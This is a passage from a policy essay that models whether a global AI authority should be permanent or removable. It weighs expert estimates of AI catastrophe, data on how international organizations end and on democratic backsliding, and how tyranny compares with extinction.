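The most recent expert forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers a survey from May and June. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Humanity could recover from many disasters of that size, so the chance of an existential one might be lower. But these estimates leave out futures in which AI takes control without killing many people.

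Past accuracy doesn't show whose risk estimates to believe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists gave risk estimates roughly ten times as high as those of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

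To use these numbers in the model, one can treat each as the chance of catastrophe without an authority. The 2026 expert forecast runs to 2100, and the table spreads the others over one century:

| Estimate | Chance | r | L × D × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| AI models, median | 10% | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Experts in 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | 0.18 | 0.018 |
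| Harvard audience, mean | 50.5% | 0.70 | 0.070 |

Only the Harvard audience's figure is above 0.04, so every other figure favors a removable authority when combined with the example's other inputs. The researchers' mean is more relevant than their median because it gives some weight to the possibility that the most worried researchers are right.

But none of these figures measures r directly. People who answer such surveys presumably expect governments and companies to take some precautions, while r is the danger when the main precaution has just disappeared, so the true r would be higher than their answers suggest. The question to researchers also had no deadline, so treating their answers as the risk over one century may make the estimate of r too high. And if the danger were concentrated in a few years, a century's average would be of little use. At 1% per month, for example, a ten-year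 lapse would probably end in catastrophe, and permanence would be far better.

### How often authorities lapse, and for how long

The best evidence about L comes from ordinary international organizations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that 11 of the 24 founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015. That works out to 0.4 to 0.7 endings per organization per century, depending on when in the nineteenth century they began.

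L might be lower for an important organization. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, counted only 26 endings among about 150 major organizations. But an authority with a fixed term could also end whenever it comes up for renewal. A 5% chance of failing at each ten-year renewal would by itself make L about 0.5.

An authority can also lapse while its organization survives. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that one country's departure doesn't generally end an organization, although the risk rises as a larger share of members leave. Dominant regional powers that leave often return, in many cases after reforms. This is reassuring for most kinds of cooperation, but if the United States left an AI authority for six years, those years would count as a lapse even if the headquarters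 stayed open.

As for D, other institutions carried on at least part of the work of 21 of the 26 major organizations that Dijkstra and colleagues studied. Nine were fully replaced, while successors to the other 12 took over only some of their functions, staff or property. Partial replacement might not be enough for AI, since a successor that inherited the authority's library but had no right to inspect data centers would not end the lapse.

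Their scores measure how much carried on, but not how quickly. In one of their cases, the International Institute of Agriculture, which collected farming statistics in Rome, effectively stopped work around 1939. Its main successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, adopted its constitution in 1945. A gap of six years would make D about 0.06. The world could manage without farming statistics until the war ended, but it might not be able to manage that long without a ban on dangerous AI. D could also be much larger for a security body, since states often don't replace those at all.

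### How often authorities turn bad

There are no data on c, the risk of capture, because no world body has ever had the powers of a global AI authority.

Forecasts about national governments are a very loose substitute for estimates of a global authority's risk of capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That implies an average chance of at least 1 in 16 for each country, or a rate of over 0.4 per century. Caplan's guess about totalitarianism in a unified world implies a rate of only about 0.03 per century. Someone who trusted the founders' safeguards could reasonably suggest 0.001.

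The result depends almost entirely on which of these values we choose for c. With the example's other inputs, permanence is better if r is above 0.008 when c is 0.001, above 0.24 when c is 0.03, and above 3.2 when c is 0.4. These thresholds correspond to a chance of catastrophe in an unprotected century of about 1%, 21% and 96%. Better surveys of AI risk can't settle whether permanence is better while c is this uncertain.

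There is slightly more evidence about u, again only from countries. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, reported in January 2025 that democracy had returned after 54% of the breakdowns since 1994. That would put u at around 0.46, although some of the remaining countries may still recover. With this value instead of 0.2, permanence is better if r is above 0.27.

Acting early to reverse democratic decline seems to matter a great deal. The successful reversals began, on average, within about five years of the start of the decline. No democracy has returned to its earlier level after more than a decade of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

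Even the recoveries may not last. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy since 1994 failed to sustain the restored level of democracy for five years. Loyalists of the old regime stay in the courts and the civil service, and new leaders come to like the powers they inherited. For an AI authority, this suggests that c might be higher after a first capture than before it.

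For a world authority, u might be even higher. Foreign pressure helped in many of the recoveries, but only the authority's own members could put pressure on it. If it had disarmed them, u could be close to 1.

### Is a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction?

In the model so far, extinction and permanent tyranny are equal losses. To relax this assumption, let m be the loss from permanent tyranny divided by the loss from extinction. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. A tyranny worth 50 loses half as much as extinction, so m is 0.5. A tyranny worth −100 is worse than extinction and loses twice as much, so m is 2.

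If catastrophes during a lapse always mean extinction, permanence is better when L × D × r is greater than m × c × (1 − u). In the example, this changes the threshold as follows:

| A permanent tyranny is | m | Permanence is better if r is above | Chance of catastrophe in an unprotected century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad as extinction | 0.25 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Half as bad | 0.5 | 0.2 | 18% |
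| Equally bad | 1 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Twice as bad | 2 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Ten times as bad | 10 | 4 | 98% |

Bostrom considers the other kinds of existential catastrophe "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, which would put m near 1. He draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second destroys all the generations that might have followed. If the main harm of extinction is the loss of a good future, a permanent tyranny does much the same harm.

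Bostrom also proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximize the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Anyone who follows it strictly treats m as 1, because the rule does not distinguish between existential catastrophes.

Tyranny seems less bad than extinction because people would still be alive, and many people have found life under dictators worth living. How much this lowers m depends on which future the tyranny is compared with. Bostrom calculates that the Earth could support at least 10^16 more human lives, while people who settled the reachable universe could live at least 10^34 years in total. A tolerable tyranny that confined humanity to Earth would preserve less than a trillionth of that larger future, so m would still be almost exactly 1. Someone who cares mainly about life on Earth, or doubts that adding more happy people makes the world better, could put m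 much lower.

The same large numbers can make tyranny far worse than extinction, because a regime that spread through space and made nearly everyone miserable would cause suffering on a scale no extinction could match. Someone who sees no loss in people never being born, but thinks it is bad to create miserable ones, could also put m well above 1. On that view, extinction harms the people alive at the time, while a permanent tyranny harms every generation.

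Another reason to lower m is that, unlike extinction, a tyranny that seems permanent might end. If such a regime had a 10% chance of collapsing and leaving a good future behind, m would fall from 1 to 0.9.

Finally, a lapse could also lead to tyranny, for example if one country won the race that followed. If every catastrophe during a lapse were a tyranny, m would appear on both sides of the formula and cancel. The view that tyranny is worse than extinction therefore supports a removable authority only to the extent that lapses lead to extinction rather than tyranny.

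### Which changes would matter most

Founders can influence some of the inputs. This table goes back to treating extinction and tyranny as equally bad, and shows how one change at a time affects the rate at which humanity loses its future:

| Change to the example | Permanent | Removable, r = 0.2 | Removable, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Lapses last 1 year instead of 10 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
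| Lapses happen half as often | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Authorities turn bad half as often | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.105 |
| People can always remove a bad authority | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| People fail to remove one 90% of the time | 0.05 | 0.065 | 0.145 |

Of the changes considered here, only shorter lapses make a removable authority better than a permanent one at both levels of danger. If lapses lasted one year, a permanent authority would be better only if r were above 4, or about 4% per year.

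The founders could shorten lapses by keeping a replacement body ready, with its own trained inspectors, an up-to-date copy of the records on AI chips, and a treaty that would take effect automatically if the main authority closed. Somebody could capture the replacement body too, but even if this raised c from 0.05 to 0.06, the removable authority's loss would rise by only 0.002, much less than the 0.018 reduction from shorter lapses at r = 0.2.

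This plan could fail more easily because of politics than because of the arithmetic. If the authority closed because the United States and China had stopped cooperating, they might reject the standby body too. It would work best against lapses that nobody wanted, such as those caused by a missed deadline or a budget dispute.

Preventing capture is worth doing under either arrangement, but it helps the permanent authority more. At r = 0.2, halving c erases the removable authority's lead. Better safeguards against coups therefore also strengthen the case for permanence, even if their developers don't intend that.

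A replacement body would also reduce the harm from frequent reviews. The experience of democracies suggests reviewing an authority at least every five years, before a bad one has time to entrench itself. Suppose this cut u from 0.2 to 0.1 but raised the number of lapses from 1 to 1.5 per century. At r = 0.2, the reviews would prevent a loss of 0.005 per century. If lapses lasted ten years, the extra ones would add a loss of 0.01, so the reviews would do more harm than good. The added loss would be only 0.001 if lapses lasted one year.
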